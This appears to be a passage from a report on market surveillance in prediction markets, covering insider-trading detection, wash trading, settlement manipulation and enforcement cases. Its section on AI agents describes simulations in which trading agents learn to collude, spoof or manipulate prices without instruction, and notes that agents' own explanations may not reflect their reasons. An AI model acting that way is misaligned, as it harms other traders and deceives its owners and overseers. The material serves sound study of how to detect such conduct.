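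Even Careless-Bug's bets have an innocent explanation. The account spread its money over several deadlines, which fits a trader who knew roughly when the attack would come, as Block Scholes suggests, but also fits one who saw rising tension and guessed. Block Scholes used Careless-Bug as its model of an insider when it searched for similar wallets, so a wallet's resemblance to that account adds little independent evidence of insider trading.

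Block Scholes began with the highest earners, which leaves out any new account that bet $60,000 on an earlier deadline and lost it all. If there were dozens of those, Careless-Bug may be the lucky one among them, but inside information becomes much more likely if there were almost none. Someone could count them using Polymarket's public records.

Losses can be ambiguous as well. Before the US captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, many of the traders who later won had first bet that he would be out in 2025, and lost. Those losses don't clear them, because Donald Trump said afterwards that the operation had been planned for a few days earlier, so an insider could have lost the same bet. When inside information could explain both wins and losses, an investigator needs evidence from outside the market.

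Gómez-Cram's group also built a filter for accounts that were created recently, traded in a single event, went inactive after the contract settled, and had large volume and profit. It flagged 1,950 accounts. One account's profit matches, to the dollar, the figure in the US indictment of a soldier over the Maduro bets. This match shows that the filter can catch a suspect whom prosecutors charged, but not how many of the other 1,949 accounts had inside information. Nechepurenko notes that nobody has reported the filter's accuracy against a list of known cases.

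Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* uses a similar profile. It calls wallets "Orcas" if they bet on few markets and topics and win more than 75% of their longshot bets. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* reports that 556 wallets fit this description. Of these, 152 were especially successful in military and defence markets, with an average win rate of 97.2%.

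The 97.2% is much less striking than it appears, because the Collective chose the wallets for their high win rates. If 10,000 people each make one longshot bet at 20 cents, about 2,000 will win by luck and have a perfect record. The Collective acknowledges that luck may explain some of the Orcas. A stronger test would be to select wallets by age, focus and bet size, without looking at results, and then check how many won.

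A trader's full history can also change how suspicious a win looks. In November 2026, the New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, reported that the trader's broader trading history suggested explanations other than insider trading.

### What works while a market is open

An exchange would prefer to identify an insider before her trades reveal a secret and before it pays her, but most of these methods rely on information that arrives too late.

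| Method | What it needs | Use before settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Price-adjusted wins | Settled bets on many separate events | Shows an account's past record |
| Mitts and Ofir's screen | Bet size, direction, timing and profit | Size and direction are available at once, but profit is not |
| Reversing trades | At least ten settled events | Shows an account's past record |
| Information Leakage Score | The time of the event | Works between the event and the payout, for a few contracts |
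| One-sided trading | Recent orders and prices | Gives a warning about a market, without naming a suspect |

A trader's past record gives some indication of how their later bets will do. Lasn graded Polymarket wallets, mainly on profit, then examined their later sports bets of $10,000 or more. The better-graded wallets won 1.57 percentage points more often than their prices implied, and the worst-graded won 2.06 points less often. The difference may help someone choose whose trades to copy, but it is far too small to identify an insider, and a new account has no grade.

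The Information Leakage Score has a narrow use after an event but before the exchange pays out. If the price of a clearly worded contract rose sharply before the news, the exchange could look into the large winners while it still held their money.

Bartlett and O'Hara's method works earlier. They divided Kalshi trading into blocks of equal volume and measured how heavily buyers favoured one side. In markets about a single person or company, one-sided trading predicted losses for market makers, and its direction predicted the outcome. The method did not work for markets on share indices, economic data or bitcoin, where one-sided trading often follows a price that can reverse. They used only prices between 30 and 70 cents, because traders tend to buy the same side once the outcome is nearly certain.

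A contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl shows the kind of trading such a warning could catch. The "yes" price fell from about 70 cents to 30 in the week before the game. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a Wall Street Journal report that Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and that fraternity members then bet that Bezos would not attend. A one-sided run of "no" purchases could alert Kalshi that someone had private information, but Kalshi could not tell from the purchases whether the buyers were fraternity brothers, members of Bezos's staff or people who had noticed the falling price.

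An exchange can also check an account's age, its source of funds and the range of markets it trades as each order arrives. In *ForesightFlow*, Nechepurenko proposes scoring new wallets on such features. This score would have given an exchange a reason to look at the Iran wallets before the strike, but it would also flag many ordinary newcomers, because people often open an account when a subject is in the news.

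### Why most flags can be wrong

Insiders are rare, so even an accurate test can produce mostly false positives. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 account-market pairs involve insider trading. A test that catches 80% of them produces 800 correct flags. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 pairs, it adds 9,990 false flags. Of the 10,790 total flags, 800, or about 7%, are correct.

In general, if b is the share of insiders, s the share of them that the test catches and f the share of innocent traders it flags, then

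share of flags that are right = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Catching more insiders barely helps. If the test caught all 1,000, about 9% of its flags would be right. Reducing the false-positive rate or searching where insiders are more common helps much more:

| Search | Insiders | Innocent pairs | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
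| All markets | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| All markets, stricter test | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| High-risk markets only | 500 | 19,500 | 1% | 400 | 195 | 67% |

The numbers are illustrative, and a stricter test would normally catch fewer insiders than the table assumes. Searching only high-risk markets also misses the 500 insiders who trade elsewhere. Still, the same flag should carry more weight in a market where few people know the outcome. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found a high longshot win rate (52%) in military markets, which is a reason to look there first.

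Running another statistical test on the flagged accounts may add little, because most tests use the same facts, such as bet size and profit. An innocent trader who makes one large, lucky bet may fail them all. Evidence from outside the market is more likely to separate insiders from innocent traders. If a search of employment records and social media found a link to the event for 60% of the flagged insiders and 2% of the flagged innocent traders, the 10,790 flags would shrink to about 680, of which roughly 70% would be correct.

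An exchange could estimate its rate of false positives by fully investigating a random sample of flagged accounts. If it flagged 10,790 accounts and investigated 200, and 14 of those had a link to the event and no convincing public source for the bet, it could estimate that about 7% of the flags were justified, with a plausible range of about 4% to 11%. The estimate would miss insiders who hid their connections well.

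## Can surveillance recognise manipulation when AI agents trade?

A manipulator has to create false activity or push a price, and either leaves patterns in the trading records, whereas an insider may leave only one well-timed bet. AI agents leave many of the same patterns as people, but their causes are harder to work out because programs that have never communicated can act alike, possibly without anyone having planned the result.

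### Finding wash trades in a network

An account that repeatedly buys and sells contracts may be wash trading, or it may be an honest market maker. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses each wallet's trading partners to distinguish the two. A market maker trades with all kinds of customers, while wash traders trade mainly with other wallets that also repeatedly open and close positions.

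Each wallet gets a starting score between 0 and 1. This is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that it got rid of almost everything it held. The method then updates every score repeatedly until the scores settle:

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of the wallet's trading partners.

The average gives more weight to partners with whom the wallet traded more.

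Suppose four wallets trade in one market. Wallet A buys 50 contracts from C, sells them to B and buys them back nine times, and then sells them back to C. Then C sells 900 contracts to D, who holds them until the market settles. A and B have traded 900 contracts with each other, A and C have traded 100, and C and D have traded 900.

| Wallet | Behaviour | Starting score | After one round | After two rounds | Final score |
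|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trades back and forth with B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B | Trades back and forth with A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| C | Makes a market | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| D | Buys and holds | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A, B and C all start at 1 because each closed a position. C's score then falls to ½ × 1 + ½ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.55, because 90% of C's trading was with D. A and B stay close to 1 because they traded mostly with each other. With a cut-off of 0.9, the method flags the 900 contracts that A and B exchanged, or 47% of the market's volume, but does not flag the market maker.

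Sirolly and colleagues choose a separate cut-off for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, so that the flagged wallets trade as little as possible with everyone else. In the example, 1,000 contracts involved A or B, and 100 of those were traded with an outsider, which is 10%, the most the method allows. If no cut-off meets this limit, the method flags nothing in that market.

Sirolly and colleagues applied this to 67.7 million Polymarket trades between November 2022 and October 2025. The overall estimate of about a quarter hides large differences between subjects and periods:

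| Polymarket trading | Share of contracts flagged |
|---|---|
| Whole period | 24% |
| Sport | 45% |
| Elections | 17% |
| Other politics | 12% |
| Crypto prices | 3% |
| Peak, December 2024 | Nearly 60% |
| June to late September 2025 | Under 5% |
| Early October 2025 | About 20% |

Polymarket charged no trading fees in this period, and many users expected it to issue a crypto token and give it free to its most active traders. Allen Sirolly told Fortune (2025) that genuine trading peaks when there is news about the events being bet on, while wash trading is more likely to peak when there are rumours about a token.

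The 24% is a share of contracts rather than money, and the two can differ greatly. One market on a Romanian presidential candidate had the fifth-highest volume on the exchange, at 326.5 million contracts, but those contracts cost only $2.6 million because most sold for a fraction of a cent. The method flagged 98.5% of that market's volume.

The estimate also depends on the cut-off. Using 0.99 for all markets would give 18%, and using 0.9 would give 29%. Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check these figures against, so the researchers looked for wallets that sent each other money directly, which suggests a common owner. One network of 1,028 linked wallets had traded 792 million contracts and lost only $511 in total. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within that network.

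That result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose some of its settings by checking how well it picked out obvious clusters. In another group of 890 wallets, it flagged only 9% of the internal trading. An older test, which searches for sets of trades that leave everyone's position unchanged, caught 72% of it, so an exchange should run both.

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applied the network method to Polymarket's geopolitical markets, using data up to September 2026, and flagged 13.8% of contracts. This result does not show that wash trading has fallen since 2025, because the paper studied different markets and calculated the scores from those markets alone.

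AI agents could cause more false positives. If D in the example were an honest bot that also closed its position, all four wallets would keep their starting score of 1. With a fixed cut-off of 0.9, the method would flag every trade, even though C and D are strangers. The method works best when some customers buy and hold, and it may need adjusting for markets where agents trade mostly with other agents.

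### Large orders and cancelled orders

A trader can also mislead others by spoofing, which means displaying a large order that she intends to cancel before anyone accepts it. If it is a buy order, other traders see apparently strong demand and raise their bids, and she sells to them at the higher price.

Market makers cancel most of their orders whenever the price changes, so a high cancellation rate doesn't prove spoofing. Surveillance software therefore looks for a repeated sequence in which an account displays a large order on one side, makes a smaller trade on the other, and soon cancels the large order. An analyst can then check whether the account treats its large and small orders differently.

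Only the exchange can run this test on Polymarket. Sirolly and colleagues point out that Polymarket matches orders off the blockchain, so the public record includes completed trades but not the order book. The outside researchers who found so much wash trading there could not have found spoofing in the same data.

For orders that are filled, a useful test is whether the price change lasts. Suppose heavy buying lifts a contract from 30 to 40 cents and, without any news, the price falls back to 32 within the hour. Then (40 − 32) ÷ (40 − 30) = 80% of the rise has reversed. If the buyer had known something about the outcome that other traders didn't, the price would more likely have stayed up. But an honest buyer in a hurry can cause the same reversal in a thin market, so the analyst also needs to check who gained from the temporary price.

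Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract pays $1 if bitcoin is worth more at the end of the window than at the start, so someone holding the contract can profit by trading bitcoin itself just before the close to move its price. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance. After the contract launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was priced near even, when a small push is most likely to decide the outcome. In those windows, about a quarter of the late price move reversed within ten seconds.

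Dai and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that holders of the contract were trading bitcoin to hedge against a loss. A contract that is almost certain to pay out hardly changes in value when bitcoin moves slightly, so its holder has little reason to hedge. Yet sides with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 34% of the time when unusually heavy late trading went against them, compared with 1% in normal windows.

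Their estimate of who profited is less certain. They classified the owners of 821 wallets as manipulators because they made money in the windows with the heaviest late trading. These owners made $8.2 million in total, but some of them may have been lucky.

In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the final ten seconds then had a sixth of its former effect, and the unusual trading largely disappeared. Dai and colleagues also report that 921 suspected wallets made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since lucky winners don't usually stay lucky. The change on Binance is better evidence because it does not depend on which wallets the researchers chose.

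### The 2024 election bets

In October 2024, a few Polymarket accounts that seemed to be acting together bet about $30 million on Donald Trump to win the presidential election. The purchases were large enough to affect his price, which rose well above 50 cents while polls showed a close race. Some observers suspected that the buyer wanted to make Trump look like the favourite, which could encourage donors and supporters.

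Polymarket investigated and said that one French trader controlled the accounts and that it had found no evidence of manipulation. The trader told the Wall Street Journal that he expected ordinary polls to understate Trump's support and had commissioned polls asking people how their neighbours would vote. If that is true, he was lawfully trading on research he had paid for.

How the trader bought is better evidence of his motive than Trump's victory, because a manipulator who bought the same contracts would have won too. A trader who believes a contract is underpriced has reason to buy patiently, so that he can get as much as possible before the price rises. One who wants a headline benefits from a quick, visible jump and may accept a loss to get it. An investigator could also check whether the trader received his polls before he placed the bets, and whether the price fell back when he stopped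 buying. Even then, a trader could sincerely expect Trump to win and also enjoy making him look strong.

Estimates of wash trading in the same election also conflict. According to Fortune (2024), the crypto research firm Chaos Labs concluded that wash trading probably made up about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market. Chaos Labs excluded likely market makers, then compared the remaining large traders' purchases, sales and holdings with their volume. Sirolly and colleagues flagged no wash trading in the markets on whether Trump or Kamala Harris would win.

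No cut-off met the method's 10% limit in those markets, so the method could not separate a group of wash traders from everyone else. Its estimate of zero therefore does not mean that the trading was genuine. Chaos Labs' figure may be too high if its filter missed some honest bots. In any case, wash trading would not explain the rise in Trump's price, since passing contracts between one's own accounts creates volume without adding to demand.

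### Agents that learn not to compete

Suppose two traders know that a contract is worth more than its price. If both buy heavily, they quickly push the price up and earn little on each contract. They earn more between them if both limit their buying, but each is then tempted to buy extra. To sustain such an arrangement, people usually have to agree on it and punish anyone who breaks it.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether programs could reach the same result without an agreement. It simulated a market in which two or more informed traders bought and sold a new asset in each period, alongside others trading at random. Each informed trader was a Q-learning program, a simple form of AI that first tries actions at random and then increasingly repeats those that have earned the most. The programs could not communicate,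 and their only goal was their own profit. They still learned to trade less aggressively, and earned more than they would have by competing.

This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs could tell from the price when one of them had traded heavily. They all responded by trading heavily for a while, which made it unprofitable for any program to start. When there was a lot of random trading, programs that traded heavily sometimes suffered large losses through bad luck. They rarely tried it again, so they never learned that it could be profitable. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices became less accurate and other people found it harder to trade. Adding more informed traders weakened the effect.

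Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and by the study's own account there was none. The objection is partly about terminology, since other traders lose money either way. But the cause matters for surveillance, because an exchange can break up an agreement by punishing the people who made it, while it has nobody to punish when a program gives up on a strategy too early.

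Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed a test for whether agents are enforcing a collusive arrangement. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. If the agents are enforcing an arrangement, the rival should retaliate and deviating should be unprofitable.

They measured the outcome on a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. In their trading market, two competing agents would each trade at an intensity of 0.71, and two members of a cartel at 0.53. If both agents traded at 0.62, the score would be (0.71 − 0.62) ÷ (0.71 − 0.53) = 0.5. They also tested agents in a second market, where two firms set prices for customers.

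| Agents | Market | Outcome | Did the rival retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | Trading | 0.86 | No, and breaking ranks paid |
| Small language model trained against copies of itself | Trading | 1.18 | No |
| GPT-5.5, given only instructions | Trading | 0.01 to 0.04 | No |
| GPT-5.2, given only instructions | Setting prices | Cartel-like in two of eight sessions | Yes, it matched price cuts |
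| Small language model trained against a rival that undercuts | Setting prices | About 1.2 | Yes, effectively in four of nine training runs |

The small model in the second row had learned to order an amount equal to the asset's value, and it did the same when it traded alone. By Tran and Yu's formula, two agents following that rule score about −1.7 with a normal amount of random trading, which is fiercer than full competition. With twice as much random trading, the same behaviour scores 1.2, which looks like a cartel. A surveillance team that looked only at profits could therefore accuse the agents of colluding when they were only following a crude rule.

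Language models may also collude when they can talk. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes an experiment with five buyers and five sellers, all run by language models, over 30 rounds. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that letting the sellers message each other made them more prone to collude, and that instructions about oversight changed their behaviour. The 2025 paper also reports that groups of sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collude than groups sharing one. Mixing models is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

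None of these experiments took place in a prediction market with real customers. A popular football contract attracts far more traders than the simulations had, and any of them can profit by competing. Q-learning also needs many repetitions, while most event contracts settle only once. The danger is greater in contracts that repeat, such as the 15-minute bitcoin contract, which gives an agent 96 rounds a day, and in thin markets with only two or three market makers. The GPT-5.5 result suggests that a customer's general-purpose agent is less likely to learn this behaviour than a program trained for months against the same rivals.

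When one market maker offers a better price, an exchange can watch how rivals respond, although it can't copy its live market and force a customer to make such an offer. Rivals that match the offer may just be competing. In Tran and Yu's price-setting market, a firm that cared only about its current profit would respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price 29% to 44% as much. The exchange should look for a larger response than ordinary competition would produce, and for prices that return to their old level once the maker stops offering the better price.

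### Agents that react alike

Agents that share a model can also move a price together by making the same mistake. The argument that a market can absorb naive traders' errors assumes those errors are independent, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out.

Shared errors could also mislead surveillance software. Suppose ten agents read an ambiguous announcement, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least eight make the same mistake is about one in 2.7 million, so eight wrong trades look like strong evidence of coordination. If all ten use the same model, and so either all misread the announcement or all read it correctly, the chance is about one in ten.

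Investigators can look for signs of whether similar trades come from one person's accounts or from strangers' agents that share a model. Accounts controlled by one person may share a source of funds or send their winnings to the same place. Strangers' agents should have separate owners and funding, and each should react to the announcement even when the others are absent. Coordinating agents would instead respond to one another's orders or messages. The price may be equally wrong in each case, and the exchange may need to pause trading before it knows the cause. But it should not freeze customers' winnings merely because their agents acted alike.

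### Manipulation that nobody planned

In March 2026, Stevie Michelle Cline, a lawyer at an AI company, wrote to the CFTC about an "intent gap". Manipulation cases usually depend on proof that someone meant to distort a price. Cline (2026) argues that an AI agent might discover a manipulative strategy because it is profitable, even though its developer didn't design the strategy and its owner didn't ask for it.

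Cline says existing legal doctrines don't close the gap. Deliberately ignoring wrongdoing counts as knowledge only if a person suspected it. An employer is liable for employees, but software is not an employee. Someone who controls a wrongdoer is liable only for acting in bad faith or knowingly causing the violation.

Cline therefore proposes that the CFTC look for "upstream scienter", meaning a guilty state of mind ("scienter" in law) among the people who developed or released the agent. Investigators would ask whether developers rewarded the agent for profit without penalising manipulation, whether its training encouraged manipulative trading, and whether someone released it without monitoring or a way to stop it. Firms that documented and tested their systems would get a presumption in their favour, which the CFTC could rebut with evidence of intent.

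Existing rules leave a smaller gap than the letter suggests. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, which Cline cites, covers reckless as well as intentional use of a manipulative device. An owner who keeps running an agent after the exchange warns her that it is distorting prices could be reckless even if she never wanted that result. She might also fail the good-faith test for people who control a wrongdoer, a possibility Cline does not discuss. The gap is widest for spoofing, because the law defines it by the intent to cancel an order before it trades. If an agent learned to spoof on its own and its owner had no warning, it is hard to say whose intent that was.

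Exchanges can also act without proving intent, by suspending an agent that disrupts trading or redesigning a contract that is easy to manipulate. When Polymarket changed how it settled the bitcoin contract, the late trading largely stopped, and no one had to show who was behind it.

Cline calls the gap "not hypothetical", but supports this with simulations. In one, spoofing was profitable against trading agents that learn from the order book, and in another, agents learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. These show that agents could learn manipulation and could also be its victims. The letter cites no confirmed case of an AI agent manipulating a prediction market. The wash-trading and bitcoin studies do not identify one either, because a wallet's trades and profits do not show what kind of software placed its orders. For the same reason, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence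 of how often such manipulation happens.

Parts of the proposal would be hard to apply. Cline wants large users of AI trading systems to disclose how they trained them and what goal they set. A trading firm could do this, but someone who connects ChatGPT to her account did not train the model and has no such records. Cline would also require exchanges to confirm, when they list a contract, that they hold these disclosures for every AI trader above a certain volume on it. An exchange cannot know who those traders will be before trading starts. Checking each large trading firm once, and again when its system changes, would be simpler than repeating the checks for thousands of new contracts a month.

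### Labels, linked accounts and decision records

An exchange could require customers to label orders from AI agents. The EU already requires trading venues to identify algorithmic orders and the algorithms behind them. With labels, a prediction market could count AI agents accurately, which Bitquery could not do from the timing of trades. It could also check whether its alerts wrongly flag agents more often than people.

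A label is easy to add to an order but hard to define. In Public's product with Kalshi, an AI model helps write the strategy and fixed code then executes it, so the customer might reasonably choose either label. The exchange could ask separately whether AI wrote the rules and whether AI chooses each trade. Some customers will still answer wrongly, and dishonest ones may lie, so the exchange should never clear an account of suspicion because a label is missing. It should keep the labels private, since other traders could exploit a particular model's known weaknesses.

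Linking accounts to the person who operates them would help more with wash trading. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since 2023, but one person may own many wallets. AI agents could cause this problem by accident. If an owner runs one agent that buys on good news and another that sells when prices look high, the two may trade with each other without her knowing. An exchange that knew they had the same owner could block the trade.

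To make these links, the exchange has to collect and protect more personal information. It also risks linking strangers who use the same app or rented server. Separate identifiers for the owner, the app and the AI model would reduce that risk and let the exchange tell whether 500 similar orders came from one person or from 500 customers of one company. On Polymarket International, where people can still trade anonymously, the owner's identifier would often be missing.

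Decision records would let an investigator see what the agent was trying to do. They should include the owner's instructions, the version of the model, the material the agent read, its messages to other agents, and every order it sent or cancelled. Storage costs little, since a year's records would fit on a memory stick if each of 200 daily orders produced 50 kilobytes of text. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the records may contain the owner's emails or a firm's trading strategy. The owner or broker could keep the records and hand over only the relevant part when an investigator asks.

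The agent's own explanation is the least reliable part of the record. Tran and Yu found that most of the language models that wrote about starting price wars never started one. An agent that writes "I am buying because the price is too low" may also have acted for another reason. An investigator can learn more by giving the model the same material again and checking whether it places the same order.

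One repeat is not enough, because language models can answer the same question differently. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of a market with the same random settings, models on their own computers gave matching answers in 94% to 98% of cases, but models they reached through OpenAI's service matched in only 23% to 45%. An investigator might therefore run the test 100 times without showing the model any other agent's orders. If the model buys the contract in 90 of the runs, a shared reaction to the news could plausibly explain a burst of similar trades. If it buys in only five, the investigator has more reason to look for messages between the agents or a common owner. She can run this test only while the AI company still offers that version of the model, so she should do it early.

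## What happens after an alert, and who answers for an agent's trade?

An exchange that finds a suspicious trade can punish the trader under its own rules, refer her to the authorities, or both. To punish her, it only has to find that she broke a rule she accepted when she opened her account. Prosecutors and the CFTC have to prove that she broke the law, which is harder, because US law often lets people trade on information that others don't have.

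### When trading on inside information is illegal

The main federal rule is the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which dates from 2011 and is modeled on the SEC's general anti-fraud rule. It bans intentional or reckless manipulation and deception in connection with futures, swaps and other commodity contracts. The CFTC treats event contracts as swaps, a broad legal category of derivative. The rule does not generally require traders to tell the other side of a trade what they know. Commodity markets depend on this freedom. For example, a grain merchant who has just agreed to a large export sale can buy futures to protect against a price rise before anyone else hears of the sale.

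Trading on inside information is a violation only if the trader also breached a duty or deceived someone. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) summarises an advisory that the CFTC's enforcement staff issued on 25 February. A trader with confidential information can break the law if she breaches an existing duty of trust and confidence, such as the one she owes her employer. Hacking a computer or lying to get the information can count as deception.

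An employee of a delivery company might learn that its orders have passed the threshold in a Kalshi contract and have a duty to keep the figure confidential. If she secretly uses it to bet, she deceives her employer, which can break the law even though she owes no duty to the people she trades against.

Suppose instead that she tells a friend, who places the bet. In securities cases, courts ask whether the person who gave the tip breached a duty for some personal benefit, and whether the friend knew about the breach. Giving a friend the chance to make money can count as a benefit. If she told him so that he could bet, both of them may be liable. If she only complained about how many orders her team was handling, and he worked out the rest, he probably did nothing illegal.

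A stranger who overhears an insider on a train has no duty to anyone. In 1984, for example, a US court ruled in favour of Barry Switzer, a college football coach who had bought shares after overhearing an executive talk to his wife at a track meet.

Kalshi's blanket ban on using inside information covers the employee, the friend and the stranger. The exchange could suspend the stranger without showing that anyone breached a duty, but it would first have to identify her, and her employment records and family connections would not link her to the company.

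Exchange rules might also extend the reach of the law. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) describes a hearing in the Van Dyke case where the judge pointed out that Polymarket's users must agree not to bet on inside information. A prosecutor could argue that someone who makes this promise while intending to break it has deceived the exchange. If courts accepted that argument, the stranger on the train could be guilty of fraud because she ticked a box when she signed up. Courts might well reject it, since a company's terms of service would then determine what is a crime.

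A trader can also break the law by misleading the market, even without betraying anyone's confidence. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* contrasts the action against Santos with the CFTC's earlier insider-trading cases. Santos knew his own travel plans and had no employer to betray, so the case rested on his misleading statements.

### A candidate's $50 bet

Matt Klein, a Minnesota state senator, was running for the US House when he bet $50 on Kalshi in October 2025 that he would win his party's nomination. He says friends had told him about the market and he was curious how it worked.

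Kalshi flagged the trade as suspicious. A $50 bet was unlikely to stand out for its size, but Kalshi bars candidates from betting any amount on their own races. Its staff contacted Klein in March 2026, and he says he cooperated. On 22 April, about six months after the bet, Kalshi announced a five-year suspension (Cohen, 2026, *Kalshi prediction site suspends three political candidates for betting*). Klein also agreed to a penalty of just over $530, more than ten times his stake.

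No court or regulator decided the case. According to WTOP's *Kalshi fines and suspends 3 congressional candidates* (2026), Klein's agreement was with Kalshi, not the CFTC. DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, said the company refers more serious matters to the CFTC or the Justice Department but had not referred this one. Even with a referral, a federal insider-trading case would have been difficult, because a candidate who trades on his own intentions is using his own information and has not clearly betrayed anyone's trust.

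Kalshi punished two other candidates on the same day. One of them, Mark Moran, an independent running for the Senate in Virginia, said he had bet $100 on himself to draw attention to prediction markets' influence on elections. He refused a settlement that would have required him to post a statement on X, and Kalshi fined him more than $6,200. A fine does little to deter someone who wants the publicity, and Moran told the Associated Press that he thought the stunt had worked.

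Mike Levin, a Democratic congressman, compared the penalties to a parking ticket. That seems about right for a $50 bet placed out of curiosity. The bigger weakness is that people suspended from Kalshi can still trade elsewhere. Kalshi has since imposed harsher penalties. In August it banned Santos for life and penalised a North Carolina candidate for betting on her own campaign, according to Roll Call's *North Carolina candidate in battleground race penalized for betting on her campaign* (2026).

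### The Van Dyke prosecution

Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, is accused of using military secrets to bet that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela. He has pleaded not guilty. The dates below come from court reports and from the allegations in the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8 December 2025 | Van Dyke starts work on the operation to capture Maduro |
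| About 26 December | He opens a Polymarket account |
| 27 December to 2 January | He places about 13 bets, all on "yes", for a total of $33,034 |
| 3 January 2026 | US forces capture Maduro, and Van Dyke withdraws most of his winnings |
| 6 January | He asks Polymarket to delete his account |
| 23 April | The Justice Department announces the charges |
| Late October | The judge refuses to dismiss the case |
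| 7 December | Trial due to start |

The soldier's alleged profit was $409,881, more than 12 times the amount he bet. News reports and social media posts about unusual trading in the Maduro contracts appeared soon after the raid. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, says the company flagged the activity and referred it to prosecutors, according to Newsmax's *US Soldier Denies Polymarket Bets on Maduro Capture* (2026). The company called the arrest proof that its system works.

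The system led to a named suspect, even though Van Dyke allegedly disguised his location. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) reports the allegation that he used a virtual private network (VPN) to reach Polymarket's offshore venue. Prosecutors announced charges 110 days after the raid, which is quick for a case involving cryptocurrency and classified information. But the alert did not keep the money on the exchange. By the time Van Dyke asked Polymarket to delete his account, he had allegedly moved most of the proceeds through a foreign cryptocurrency vault to a new brokerage account.

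The case is the first in which the Justice Department or the CFTC has alleged insider trading on a prediction market. It is also the first insider-trading case under the "Eddie Murphy rule", which Congress added to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010. The rule bars federal employees from trading for personal gain on non-public information they get through their jobs. Its nickname comes from *Trading Places*, a film in which crooked traders try to profit from a stolen government crop report.

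Van Dyke's lawyers have said the case will probably depend more on the law than on the facts. One dispute is whether his contracts were swaps. To prove commodities fraud, prosecutors must show that the contracts were "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The defence says that he was gambling and that Maduro's removal had no direct economic result. Prosecutors reply that an investor in Venezuelan government debt, or a business that depends on Venezuelan oil, could have used the same contracts as a hedge.

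Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains that Judge Margaret Garnett left this question for the trial. The prosecution seems to have the better argument, because the test covers potential consequences and a change of government in an oil-exporting country plainly has some. The defence would have a stronger case if the contract were about which word a politician will use in a speech. The answer also matters to the CFTC, which has brought a civil case on the same theory. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading*, the agency wants Van Dyke to give up his profits, pay penalties and accept a permanent trading ban.

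The wire fraud charge, which carries the longest maximum sentence at 20 years, requires that he took property but does not require a swap. One of his lawyers asked who would receive restitution, since nobody can work out who lost money to him. Garnett has accepted the government's claim that the secret plan was property, relying on a 1979 ruling about confidential records that identified government informants. The defence cited a 2022 decision that advance news of Medicare payment rates was not property. Garnett considered that case different because the payment rates were a matter of regulation, while the plan had value to the military.

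Van Dyke also argues that he could not have known his bets were illegal, because nobody had faced such charges before. Garnett answered that there is always a first time, according to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026). Van Dyke's lawyers want to present evidence that other soldiers traded on secrets too. The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reports Garnett as saying that other people's conduct is irrelevant unless Van Dyke can at least show that he knew of it and was told it was legal.

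Finally, the defence says that prosecutors cannot show why the trial belongs in New York, according to ABC Audio's *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). Van Dyke was based in North Carolina and used an offshore venue, though Polymarket's operator has its headquarters in Manhattan. If the government lost on this point, the ruling would not decide whether such bets are legal. Even a verdict on the swap question would not bind other courts, so exchanges may have to wait for an appeal before they know what the law covers.

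### How many cases can the authorities pursue?

In early 2026 Kalshi was referring cases to law enforcement at a rate of more than 80 a year, and Polymarket had referred nearly 100 wallets. There are far fewer public federal cases. Akin lists Van Dyke, Santos and Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer accused of using internal search data to trade on the company's "Year in Search" rankings.

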